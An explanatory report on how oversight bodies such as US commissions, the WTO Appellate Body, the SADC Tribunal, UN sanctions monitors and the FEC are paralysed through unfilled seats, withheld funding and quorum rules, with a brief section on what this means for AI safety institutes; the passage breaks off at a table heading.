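# How oversight bodies are paralysed by withheld appointments, funding and quorum, and what this means for AI safety institutes

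## How can an oversight body be stopped without being abolished?

An oversight body is a regulator, tribunal, inspectorate or expert evaluator whose job is to check the conduct of others. For example, election commissions check campaign money, labour boards check employers, and trade tribunals check states. Most such bodies rest on a statute or a treaty, but governments often stop them without repealing it, by leaving seats empty or withholding money. The body is then paralysed, meaning it still exists in law but cannot take the decisions its mandate requires. This happened to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body and the US Federal Election Commission. Some of the same methods would work on the bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models.

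Oversight bodies often lack the members they need to act, at least in the United States. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists fifteen federal commissions that were in this position for at least a month between January and early October 2025. The immediate cause was presidential dismissals in eight cases, resignations in three and expired terms in three. The remaining body, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, has never had a board. President Obama nominated people for ten of its thirteen seats, but a Senate committee did not act on the nominations, and neither of the next two presidents nominated anyone in the following eight years.

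### What a working body needs

An oversight body needs a legal basis, appointed members, enough of them to make decisions, money, access to those it oversees, and freedom to publish its findings. Somebody has to provide each of these, most of them repeatedly, and can choose not to.

The legal basis is the most secure of the things an oversight body depends on, if it is a permanent statute. But some laws expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them, and if a minister created the body by decision, the next minister can change its remit without repealing a law. Appointments are less secure. In the United States, the president usually has to nominate someone and the Senate has to confirm them, and either step can fail.

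Funding also takes two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits spending on a body, such as up to $50 million a year for an inspectorate. An appropriation is the legislature's grant of money for a set period, such as $20 million for the inspectorate this year. A legislature can pass the first but not the second, or use the second to shrink the body. From fiscal year 1993, the US Congress funded only three commissioners at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, although the commission's founding law provides for five.

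An oversight body's access depends on whether it has powers of its own. An inspector with a legal right of entry can enter a factory without the owner's consent, while an evaluator who works by invitation needs a new invitation each time. Blocking publication attracts the least notice. If a report has to go to a minister first, the minister can withhold it.

### Quorums and vacancies

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be in office or present for a body to make decisions. It prevents a small group from acting in the name of the whole. Without one, the minority on a board split three to two could meet and make decisions while the other three were away. A fixed quorum stays the same when seats are vacant. If a nine-seat board has a fixed quorum of five and only five members are left, all five must attend. A sitting-member quorum is a share of the members in office, so it falls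 as seats empty. If the same board instead required a majority of sitting members, three of the remaining five would be enough.

Among the 76 US commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, Congress wrote a fixed quorum into 28 statutes and a sitting-member quorum into only four. Eight more statutes require "a majority" without specifying a majority of what, and 35 don't set a quorum. Commissions in that last group have mostly had to write their own rule, and more of them chose a sitting-member quorum (nine) than a fixed one (six). This pattern seems to reflect legislators' greater concern for deliberation and commissioners' greater concern for being able to keep operating.

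A board with *n* seats and a fixed quorum of *q* can act with up to *n* − *q* seats vacant, but one more vacancy stops it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work, has five seats and a quorum of three, so it cannot act with three vacancies. It already had one empty seat in January 2025 when President Trump removed two of the four remaining commissioners, leaving it one member short of a quorum.

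Voting rules can have the same effect as a quorum. The US Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, has four seats and no quorum rule, but its statute requires three members to approve any action. It therefore halts at the second vacancy. (In general, if the law demands more favourable votes than *q*, that larger number takes the place of *q* in the formula.)

If a quorum is a majority of sitting members, a board loses its quorum only when every seat is vacant, because one member is a majority of one. After President Trump removed every other member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency announced that the one remaining member was a quorum. This rule keeps the board working, but it also lets whoever decides which member remains give that person all of the board's powers. Bednar and Phillips argue that a commission that cannot act may be better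 than one that can act but has only a few like-minded members left.

An agency with a single head is easier to keep running than a commission. US law lets the president name an acting official when the head's post is vacant, but with few exceptions that law does not cover members of commissions. A commission seat therefore usually stays empty until the full appointment process is complete.

### How long a board lasts if nobody appoints

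A hypothetical Dam Safety Board has five seats, five-year terms and a fixed quorum of three. One term ends every 31 December. The board is full on 1 January of year 1, and the government appoints nobody from that day on.

| After 31 December of | Members left, no holdover | With a fixed quorum of three | With a majority of sitting members | Members left, one-year holdover | With holdover and a fixed quorum of three |
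|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | works | works | 5 | works |
| Year 2 | 3 | works | works | 4 | works |
| Year 3 | 2 | halted | works | 3 | works |
| Year 4 | 1 | halted | works | 2 | halted |
| Year 5 | 0 | halted | halted | 1 | halted |

Holdover is a rule that lets a member stay after the term ends until a successor arrives. Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, may stay for up to a year. If one term ends every *s* years and holdover lasts *h* years, a full board halts (*n* − *q* + 1) × *s* + *h* years after appointments stop. For the Dam Safety Board that is three years without holdover and four with it. If appointments stopped on the day a president began a four-year term, holdover would let the board keep working until the end of the term instead of halting a year earlier.

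Bednar and Phillips found holdover in 58 of their 76 commissions, and 33 of these set no time limit, so a member whose term has expired may stay until a successor arrives. Expired terms alone cannot halt such a commission. Departures still can, because holdover permits members to stay but does not require them to. In February 2025 Raymond Limon retired from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears the appeals of dismissed federal employees, on the last day of his term, although the law would have let him serve another year.

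Dismissal is faster still. Removal protection means that a member can be dismissed only for stated causes; the US labour board's statute, for instance, allows dismissal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bednar and Phillips count such rules in 27 of 76 commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* lists them in 16 of 33, because it covers only bodies with at least one full-time member whom the Senate confirms. Where protection is missing or courts will not enforce it, a commission can lose all its members in one evening. Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026) reports that this happened in July, when the president dismissed two members of the Election Assistance Commission and a third resigned. According to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, the administration relied on a Supreme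 Court decision from the previous month about the president's power of removal.

Default appointment can also limit the damage by giving the choice to a named third party if those who should appoint fail to do so in time. For example, if the minister names nobody within 90 days, the chief justice picks. US commissions have almost nothing like this. The closest equivalent is at the Export-Import Bank, where the loss of a quorum brings in a temporary board, most of whose members serve because of another office they hold. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, is more typical. If the president doesn't nominate a new member within 180 days, the president must send the Senate an explanation and a plan, but nothing happens if the plan also fails.

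An oversight body can delegate some of its powers to a smaller group of members or to staff. The National Mediation Board, which handles labour disputes on railways and airlines, once delegated its powers to a single member so that it could keep working through two vacancies, and a federal appeals court accepted this. A board must delegate before it loses its quorum, because it cannot vote to do so afterwards.

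### Why neglect costs less than repeal

In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) gave that name to these methods of undermining an agency's capacity to do what its statute requires. Presidents do this by leaving the agency short of staff and permanent leaders, pushing its experts aside, moving its resources elsewhere, burying it in busywork or damaging its reputation. Freeman and Jacobs contrast this with "substantive" deregulation, which weakens or repeals particular rules. Their examples come mostly from the first Trump administration, but they also find the practice under Nixon and Reagan and expect that presidents of any party could use it.

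An administration that repeals a rule must usually publish its proposal and its reasons, and opponents can sue. The US law that imposes these duties exempts matters of agency management and personnel, and courts generally hold that it does not cover the president. Someone who objects to a vacancy therefore has few grounds to sue, which explains much of the appeal of leaving posts unfilled. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that any remedy has to come from Congress.

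Repealing an oversight body's statute requires majorities in both chambers to vote on the record against it, and they may have to explain to voters why nobody should check election machines or dams. A board can keep working only if the president and the Senate agree on a new member every year or two, for as long as it exists. A single unwilling party can block a repeal or an appointment, so an opponent who could never win a repeal can still stop the board by waiting for members' terms to expire and blocking their replacements. The White House also does not usually face significant outside pressure to submit nominations, according to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago.

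Neglect is also easy to deny. A seat may be empty because the president wants the board to stop, because the search for a candidate is slow, or because the Senate is sitting on the name, and from outside these look much the same. They are often innocent, too. Presidents on average take longer to nominate people to commissions than to agencies with a single head, and senators of the other party tend to hold out until the president pairs his own candidate with one of theirs. A long vacancy is therefore weak evidence of intent by itself. It becomes stronger when the president has announced the aim, as President Trump did in his first term when he vowed to eliminate the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board and then declined to fill its seats. (Deniability is no use to a president who wants the credit. Dismissals make headlines, and sometimes that is the idea.)

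### Paralysis, sidelining, deadlock and capture

An oversight body can fail in other ways, and they are worth keeping apart because they need different cures.

Paralysis is often partial, and it ends when somebody fills the seats or releases the money. Legis1 notes that the Election Assistance Commission cannot update its voting system guidelines without commissioners. Yet Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*, reported in October that the commission had kept up much of its core work. For people who need a ruling, a partly paralysed tribunal can be worse than no tribunal. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022. Its judges went on issuing initial decisions, but the board could not decide appeals, and a federal court would not let employees skip the board and sue directly. By the time the quorum returned, 3,800 cases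 were waiting.

An oversight body is sidelined when it still does its work but its findings never reach the public or decision-makers. An example is a fully staffed inspectorate whose reports go to the ministry and no further. A legal duty to publish might help such a body, but new appointments would not.

Partisan deadlock occurs only when a board is full or nearly full. The Federal Election Commission needs four of six votes for its main decisions, and its members must come from more than one party. The Congressional Research Service observes that four agreeing votes can therefore be hard to find even when every seat is filled. Because the members have met and voted but failed to agree, filling vacancies helps only slightly.

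Capture is the hardest of these to see because it would not show in a body's calendar or accounts. A captured body still has its members and budget, and still makes and publishes decisions, but it has come to serve those it should be checking.

### Where AI safety institutes differ

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without the power to give orders. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, which does regulate, is the exception among their close relatives. The paper also records a worry about capture, namely that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. The American body,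 now called CAISSI, works through "voluntary agreements" with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Most institutes have no multi-member board, so a hostile government has no quorum to break, and an acting director can step in when the director leaves. But a government can still change an institute's remit, cut its budget or keep its results unpublished, and a developer can decline to hand over its next model.

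## How can one government stop an international tribunal or monitor?

Many international tribunals can fill a seat or renew a mandate only if all their member governments agree. Any one of those governments can therefore paralyse the tribunal by withholding its consent for long enough, even though no president can dismiss the tribunal's members and no single parliament controls its budget. The best-known case is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It was the final court of appeal in trade disputes between states until December 2019, when the United States' refusal to agree to new members left it with too few to hear a case.

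### How a WTO dispute runs

A WTO member that thinks another member's tariff or subsidy breaks the rules must first ask for talks. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel, a tribunal of usually three people who sit for that one case. The panel writes a report, and either side may appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. The outcome becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all the WTO's members, adopts it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate, for example with extra tariffs.

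The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) gives the Appellate Body seven members, who serve four-year terms, renewable once. Three members must hear each case, which creates a fixed quorum of three, so a fifth vacancy halts the body. The Dispute Settlement Body must appoint members, and "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but the treaty does not let anyone else make the appointments if it fails to, or let members stay on until they are replaced.

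The Dispute Settlement Body decides by consensus, meaning that no member at the meeting formally objects. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, the same rule let a government that had lost a case block the ruling against it. The negotiators of the 1994 treaty reversed the rule for the main steps of a dispute, which now go ahead unless every member opposes them, including the side that benefits. They kept the ordinary rule for appointments to the Appellate Body, so any member at the meeting can block an appointment by objecting.

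| Step | Rule | What one unwilling government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | Automatic at the second request, unless all members oppose it | Delay it by one meeting |
| Choosing the panellists | The parties agree, or after 20 days either can ask the Director-General to choose | Delay it by a few weeks |
| Adopting a panel's ruling | Automatic within 60 days, unless all members oppose it or a party appeals | Appeal, if it is a party |
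| Appointing Appellate Body members | Consensus | Block it for as long as it likes |
| Authorising retaliation | Automatic on request, unless all members oppose it | Send the amount to arbitration |

Governments often briefly delay a dispute panel by objecting to the first request for one. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new US duties. If Brazil asks again, a US objection will not stop the panel. In February 2026, China's second request produced a panel on India's incentives for car and renewable energy manufacturers, after an objection had blocked its first.

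At the WTO's panel stage, a respondent gains little by rejecting every proposed panellist. After 20 days, the other side can ask the Director-General, who heads the WTO's secretariat, to name the panel, which takes ten days at most. There are also no standing panel seats to leave empty. Panels therefore kept working after the appeal stage had stopped. However, a default appointment of this kind depends on someone holding the appointer's post. The WTO had no Director-General from September 2020 to February 2021, for much of that time because the United States alone opposed the leading candidate.

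### How the seats emptied

In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body. It complained that rulings he had helped write addressed questions the parties had not raised. Other governments protested, but in November they and the United States agreed on two new members, and the body was full again.

The Trump administration went further in 2017 and refused to let selection start for any vacancy. Two members finished their final terms that year, and a third resigned to become South Korea's trade minister. In August 2018 the United States denied a second term to Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing of Mauritius, which cut the body to three members, the fewest that can hear an appeal (Raja, 2018, *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment*). Two of the three finished their terms on 10 December 2019. The last member, Hong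 Zhao of China, left at the end of November 2020.

The body lost its quorum about two and a half years after the first unfilled vacancy. The United States did not have to dismiss anyone, persuade an ally or win a vote.

The Biden administration kept the blockade in place, and the second Trump administration has continued it. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) describes the American concerns as having "persisted across U.S. Administrations". Most other members propose at meeting after meeting to begin filling the seats, and the United States needs only a short statement to block the proposal each time. It did so for the 95th time on 24 February 2026, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). On 24 November, Colombia introduced the proposal on behalf of 132 members, the 102nd time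 it had been put forward, and the United States again declined (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

### Appeals into the void

The loss of the appeal stage also lets a losing government block a panel's ruling by appealing it. Once a party has appealed, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider the panel's report for adoption until the appeal is complete. This rule was harmless when an appeal was supposed to last 90 days at most, but an appeal that nobody can hear never ends, so the ruling never becomes binding. This "appeal into the void", as trade lawyers call it, gives losing governments back roughly the veto that the 1994 reform took away.

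A government that loses a WTO case can also keep an unlawful tariff for years and owe nothing for that period. WTO remedies apply only to the future, and they become available only after the whole appeals process is over (Pahis, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, 2024).

Pahis reviewed the 25 panel reports issued from 2020 to the end of 2022 and found that parties had appealed 18 of them into the void. In 22 of the 25 disputes, the parties were not bound by the main agreement to arbitrate appeals, so parties appealed into the void in about four in five of the disputes where they were free to do so. Respondents filed 17 of the 18 appeals. A complainant that loses has little to gain from an appeal that nobody will hear, since the measure it challenged stays in force either way. Appealing into the void therefore favours the side accused of breaking the rules.

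The United States filed eight of those 18 appeals and India three. Morocco, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, the European Union, Pakistan and China filed one each. Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body* gives a count of 32 by April 2025, but it is a weaker source (its breakdown of the US appeals does not match Pahis's). Governments have appealed at least two more rulings since then. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on EU duties on stainless steel.

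The other was an American appeal. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled for China in a dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022. The law gives larger tax credits to energy projects that use American-made parts, and the panel found that these bonuses violated three WTO agreements (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed to the Appellate Body on 24 February, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments to that body for the 95th time. Kanth calls the two moves contradictory. They are contradictory in principle, but they work well together as tactics, because the appeal protects the tax credits only while the Appellate Body's seats are empty.

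The blockade also hurts the United States. In 2023 a WTO panel ruled that China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods were unlawful. China appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the United States could not enforce the ruling.

Some governments use the threat of an appeal without filing one. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Chinese Taipei (the WTO's name for Taiwan) in a dispute over India's tariffs on technology products. The two sides have repeatedly asked the other members to postpone adopting the ruling. One request, for a delay until 27 October 2026, followed eight earlier ones, according to Third World Network, which reports on trade negotiations. China and Türkiye are doing the same with a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) explains that one such postponement preserves the parties'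 existing rights, including the right to appeal, while they go on talking. The winner still has to bargain for compliance, and presumably accepts the delay because refusing would only provoke the appeal.

### Fewer complaints, and against different governments

Governments still file complaints even though losers can ignore rulings, but they file fewer. Pahis counted 22 new disputes from 2020 to 2022, or about seven a year, compared with an average of 24 a year over the preceding quarter-century. Filing has since recovered somewhat. Members began 10 disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The trade law blog post *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) confirms that the 2025 total was the highest in six years.

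Howse (2023), in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, took the continued filing as a sign that governments still trust the panels. Pahis calls the evidence mixed. He thinks the risk of an appeal into the void is almost certainly one reason for the fall, but notes that 14 of the 22 disputes involved at least one government free to make such an appeal.

The comparison with the long-run average probably overstates the effect, because complaints were already becoming rarer. In *Litigating Rivalry*, Comerma (2026) assembled all 327 disputes brought against the EU, the United States, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025. Added together, her figures fall from 80 complaints in 1995–2000 to 45 in 2011–2015, rise to 51 in 2016–2020, then drop to 30 in 2021–2025. The last drop, of about two-fifths, is a fairer measure of what happened after the Appellate Body stopped functioning, though that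 period also includes the pandemic.

In the same data, complaints against the United States fell from 32 to nine between the last two periods, while complaints against the EU rose from five to 11. One explanation is that a complaint against the EU is now more useful than one against the United States, because the EU, unlike the United States, has agreed to binding arbitration of appeals with many of its trading partners. The earlier US figure was unusually high because President Trump's first round of tariffs set off a burst of complaints in 2018. But his far broader tariffs of 2025 set off no comparable burst, which fits the idea that governments see less point in suing a respondent that can ignore the result. The numbers are small, so they are weak evidence on their own.

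There is less evidence about settlement. Comerma counts a dispute as resolved if the parties reached an agreed solution, the respondent reported that it had complied, the ruling required nothing further, or the complaint ended or was withdrawn. By that definition, about half the complaints against the EU, the United States and China were resolved, and 36% of those against Russia. She concludes that states continue to settle disputes despite the crisis. But she doesn't compare the rates before and after 2019, so we can't tell from her figures whether settling has become harder.

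The blockade has also failed to remove the case law that the United States objected to. Howse read the panel rulings issued after 2019 and found that panels still followed the Appellate Body's precedents closely, and that the parties rarely asked them to do otherwise. Some people in Washington had welcomed the end of the Appellate Body as a chance to escape those precedents, but it also removed the body that could have revised them.

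Some governments have prepared to enforce rulings themselves. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the bloc to impose countermeasures when it wins before a panel and the other side refuses arbitration, then files an appeal that no one can hear. This works for an economy the size of the EU, but a small exporting country that wins a case against the United States could not make a comparable threat.

### The American complaints and the replies

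METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five US complaints about the Appellate Body: it missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, let former members go on hearing cases, gave opinions on issues it didn't need to decide, reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws, and treated its own reports as precedent.

The WTO treaty clearly supports the first American complaint. It requires that "in no case shall the proceedings exceed 90 days", and the Appellate Body often took longer in its later years. The complaint about domestic law rests on a provision that limits appeals to questions of law. The United States regards the meaning of a country's own statute as a question of fact, which the Appellate Body would have no power to review.

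The complaint about former members concerns a kind of holdover. The treaty has none, but the Appellate Body had adopted a working rule that let members finish appeals begun before their terms ended, so that cases could keep moving through a vacancy. It had used the rule for two decades without much objection. In 2017 the United States argued that only the Dispute Settlement Body could decide who was a member, and gave the rule as one of its reasons for refusing to fill seats, which created more vacancies. A holdover written into the treaty would not have been open to this objection.

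The United States also objects to the substance of the Appellate Body's rulings. It says the body repeatedly broke the treaty's rule that panels and the Appellate Body cannot "add to or diminish the rights and obligations" that members agreed to. The longest dispute was over "zeroing", an American method of calculating duties on dumped goods, which are goods sold abroad for less than at home. Suppose a product costs $100 in its home market, and the exporter sells one unit in America for $90 and another for $110. On average there is no dumping. Zeroing counts the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, so the average margin is $5 and a duty follows. The anti-dumping agreement does not mention the practice by name, but the Appellate Body ruled against it in case after case. Successive US administrations held that the body had invented a prohibition to which the United States never agreed.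 In November 2026 the US delegation referred to a list of 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and rejected the argument that the body should operate fully while talks on reform continue.

The other members reply that the treaty requires all members to fill vacancies, even while reform talks are unfinished. Defenders of the Appellate Body also point out that appeals had become much larger and that empty seats made the delays worse.

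Other WTO members have also conceded a good deal. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that answered the US complaints one by one. It would have held the Appellate Body to 90 days unless the parties agreed to an extension, and let departing members finish only appeals that had already had a hearing. It would also have treated domestic law as fact, ruled out unnecessary opinions and stated that rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that new wording would not help because the Appellate Body had disregarded the existing rules, and that WTO members first had to understand why. That position is coherent, but it includes no change that would end the blockade. Whether or not the complaints justify a blockade, the refusal suggests that missed deadlines and working rules were not the main obstacle.

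### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020, 19 WTO members, counting the EU as one, created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the Appellate Body. It uses an article of the 1994 treaty that lets members settle a dispute by arbitration if both sides agree. Participants promise in advance that, as long as the Appellate Body cannot sit, appeals in disputes among them will go to three arbitrators, drawn by rotation from a pool of ten. The parties must accept the award.

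Governments have to make the promise before a dispute arises because of the incentives Pahis describes. At that point, a government doesn't know whether it will be accusing or accused, so it has reason to want a fair procedure. Once a panel has ruled, the losing respondent knows it would be better off appealing into the void.

The arrangement's rules also meet several American complaints. They give the arbitrators 90 days to finish and limit them to the issues necessary to resolve the dispute. In the first case, Colombia appealed a ruling against its duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the arbitrators issued their award in December 2022, within the limit. Howse notes that they also applied a rule that the Appellate Body had in effect ignored, which requires deference to national anti-dumping authorities. Türkiye is not a participant, but it made a similar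 one-off agreement with the EU for a dispute about medicines. The arrangement produced another award in July 2025, in a dispute between the EU and China over court orders about patents.

The arrangement has been used very little, but the number of awards understates its effect. Of the first five panel reports in disputes where the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, respondents appealed only two, and the losing side let the other three stand. In disputes without such an agreement, the losing side appealed about four times in five, even though nobody could hear the appeal. Five cases can't prove much, but they suggest that governments appeal less when someone can hear the case.

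By April 2026 the arrangement had grown to cover 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The 61 include the EU and each of its 27 member states. The MPIA members' *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea or Türkiye.

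The arrangement does not bind governments that stay out of it, and they filed 15 of the 18 appeals into the void that Pahis counted. In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU complains that it repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration in a dispute over raw materials, but Indonesia appealed into the void instead. Participants can also appeal into the void in disputes with outsiders, and the EU, China and Pakistan filed the other three appeals in such disputes. The participants choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so a single hostile participant could in principle block appointments to it, as the United States did with the Appellate Body, though none has tried so far.

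### The vote that nobody has called

The members may already be able to get around the blockade by voting. The agreement that founded the WTO lets them decide by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote each, when they can't reach consensus. Since 2017 some trade lawyers have proposed that the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, appoint Appellate Body members this way. The 132 sponsors of the appointments proposal make up about four-fifths of the membership, so they would easily win a vote.

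The legal objection comes from a footnote to the same provision, under which the Council can act only by consensus when it meets as the Dispute Settlement Body. Supporters of a vote answer that the Council could act in its own name. They add that the duty to fill vacancies binds every member, and that a rule about decision-making cannot give one member the right to abolish a court that the treaty requires. Neither reading is clearly wrong, and the question cannot be settled authoritatively because the only tribunal with the power to do so has no members.

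The political objection has probably mattered more. WTO members almost never vote, and many of the 132 have farm subsidies or tariffs that they would not want put to a majority. Voting on appointments would set a precedent for that. The United States could also respond by ignoring the new appointees' rulings, withholding its budget contribution or leaving. The blockade therefore persists partly because of the consensus rule and partly because the other members judge that forcing a vote would be worse for them than living without appeals.

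### The SADC Tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, had a tribunal in Windhoek that heard complaints from individuals as well as states. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized without compensation. It found that Zimbabwe had denied them access to a court and discriminated against them because of their race. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the Tribunal reported the refusal to the Summit, made up of the bloc's heads of state and government, which could act against a member.

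In August 2010 the Summit ordered a review of the Tribunal's role and did not renew judges' expiring terms. The consultants SADC hired for the review concluded that the Tribunal was lawfully constituted and its rulings were binding. In May 2011 the Summit nonetheless barred the Tribunal from hearing any case, new or pending, and decided not to replace the judges whose terms had ended or were about to end.

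The SADC Summit decides by consensus, so Zimbabwe could have blocked renewals on its own, but it didn't need to because the other leaders went along. Any of them could have vetoed the tribunal's suspension, and none did. By contrast, almost every other WTO member opposes the American blockade.

In 2014 the leaders adopted a protocol for a new tribunal that would hear only disputes between states, so a farmer in Campbell's position could not bring a case. Governments in the region rarely sue each other. Ten years later the protocol still lacked the ratifications to take effect. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that President Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part in the Tribunal's suspension and signing the protocol, and his successor withdrew the signature. The ruling bound only South Africa and did not restore the Tribunal.

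### The monitors of sanctions on North Korea

A single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can end a monitor's work by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to investigate and report on breaches of its sanctions on North Korea, and had to renew the panel's mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, although thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had recently been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, so Russia was in effect voting on an investigation of itself. The experts stopped work at the end of April.

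The sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The monitors' mandate would expire unless the Council passed a resolution to renew it, so Russia could end the monitoring with a veto.

The Security Council reversed this default in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China dispute that their use of it was valid.

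In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to carry on the panel's work. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia can't end the team because it has no vote in it. But the team has no Council mandate, so UN members have no duty to help it, and its findings do not go to the Council's sanctions committee as an official expert report. All eleven governments are also on one side of the dispute. The old panel included experts from Russia and China, which slowed its work and softened some of its wording, but a finding they had signed was harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

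### The investigators of chemical attacks in Syria

In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The OPCW's existing mission in Syria established whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, and the joint team was to identify who had used them. It blamed the Islamic State group for some attacks and the Syrian government for others, including the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Between 24 October and 17 November 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate, and the mandate lapsed.

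The states that wanted the work to continue took it to the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto. Each party to the treaty has one vote, and a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide matters of substance. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in 2019 and, in its first report in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. States also have no veto in the UN General Assembly, which appoints the UN's scientific panel on AI.

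Moving the work to a new team took time. When a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018, no international body had a mandate to assign blame. The new team did not publish its finding that the Syrian air force was responsible until January 2023.

The successor also lacks the Security Council's authority. The Council had ordered all parties in Syria to cooperate with the joint team, and could have imposed sanctions based on the team's findings if no permanent member vetoed them. The strongest measure the OPCW has taken on its own was to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation in 2021. The Assad government refused to recognise the new team or let it into the country, so the investigators had to rely on witnesses abroad, satellite images, and samples and munition fragments that others had collected.

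## What did the US Federal Election Commission lose when it lost its quorum?

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the civil side of US campaign finance law, which limits what people may give to candidates for federal office and requires campaigns to disclose their donors. On 1 May 2025 it had three commissioners left, one fewer than it needs for almost any decision. Nineteen months later it still had no quorum, the longest gap in its history. Its staff kept publishing campaign accounts, but the commission could not open investigations, fine campaigns or give candidates official answers about what the law allows.

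### Six seats and four votes

Congress created the commission in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The president chose two of the six voting members, and the leaders of the House and the Senate chose two each. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), and since then the president has nominated all six, subject to Senate confirmation. Under the original design, a president who appointed nobody could have left only two seats empty, and the other four members would have been enough to meet today's voting rule.

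That rule requires four votes for nearly every substantive action. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett 2025), a briefing for Congress, lists the actions that need four votes, including hearings, regulations, investigations, enforcement actions, audits, advisory opinions, official forms, and starting or defending lawsuits. No party may hold more than three seats, so each of these needs at least one vote from outside the largest party. The commission has usually had three Republicans and three Democrats.

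Commissioners serve a single six-year term, and two terms end every second April. Members whose terms have ended may stay, with full powers, until a successor takes office, however long that takes. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who joined in 2002, was still serving in January 2025.

The commission loses its quorum at the third vacancy. The party limit makes that point easier to reach, because if all the members from one party leave, the three from the other party cannot act without them.

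### Deadlock with a full commission

Even with all six members, the commission can deadlock three to three. IVN's *Partisan Gridlock and the FEC* cites a finding by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center that about 40% of substantive enforcement votes between 2017 and 2020 ended in deadlock. Bradley Smith, a former Republican chair, told Connecticut Public (2020) that talk of frequent deadlock was "probably vastly overstated" because most cases are routine. Both accounts can be true because the 40% covers only substantive votes.

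The commission often dismisses a complaint after a tied vote. Some lawyers treat a tie as permission to test the limits of the law, while others say it leaves the legal question unsettled. But the commissioners have at least considered the case. Without a quorum, they cannot vote on it, and it stays open while the time limit for penalties runs down.

A divided commission also gets a good deal of work done. It closed 154 enforcement cases and negotiated $1,045,500 in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to the FEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). It had a quorum for only the first seven months of that year. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the campaign group Public Citizen, has criticised the commission's partisan splits for years, but argues in its *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences*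 that having no commission is "far worse" than having a divided one.

### Four losses of quorum

| Without a quorum | Length | Members left | Immediate cause |
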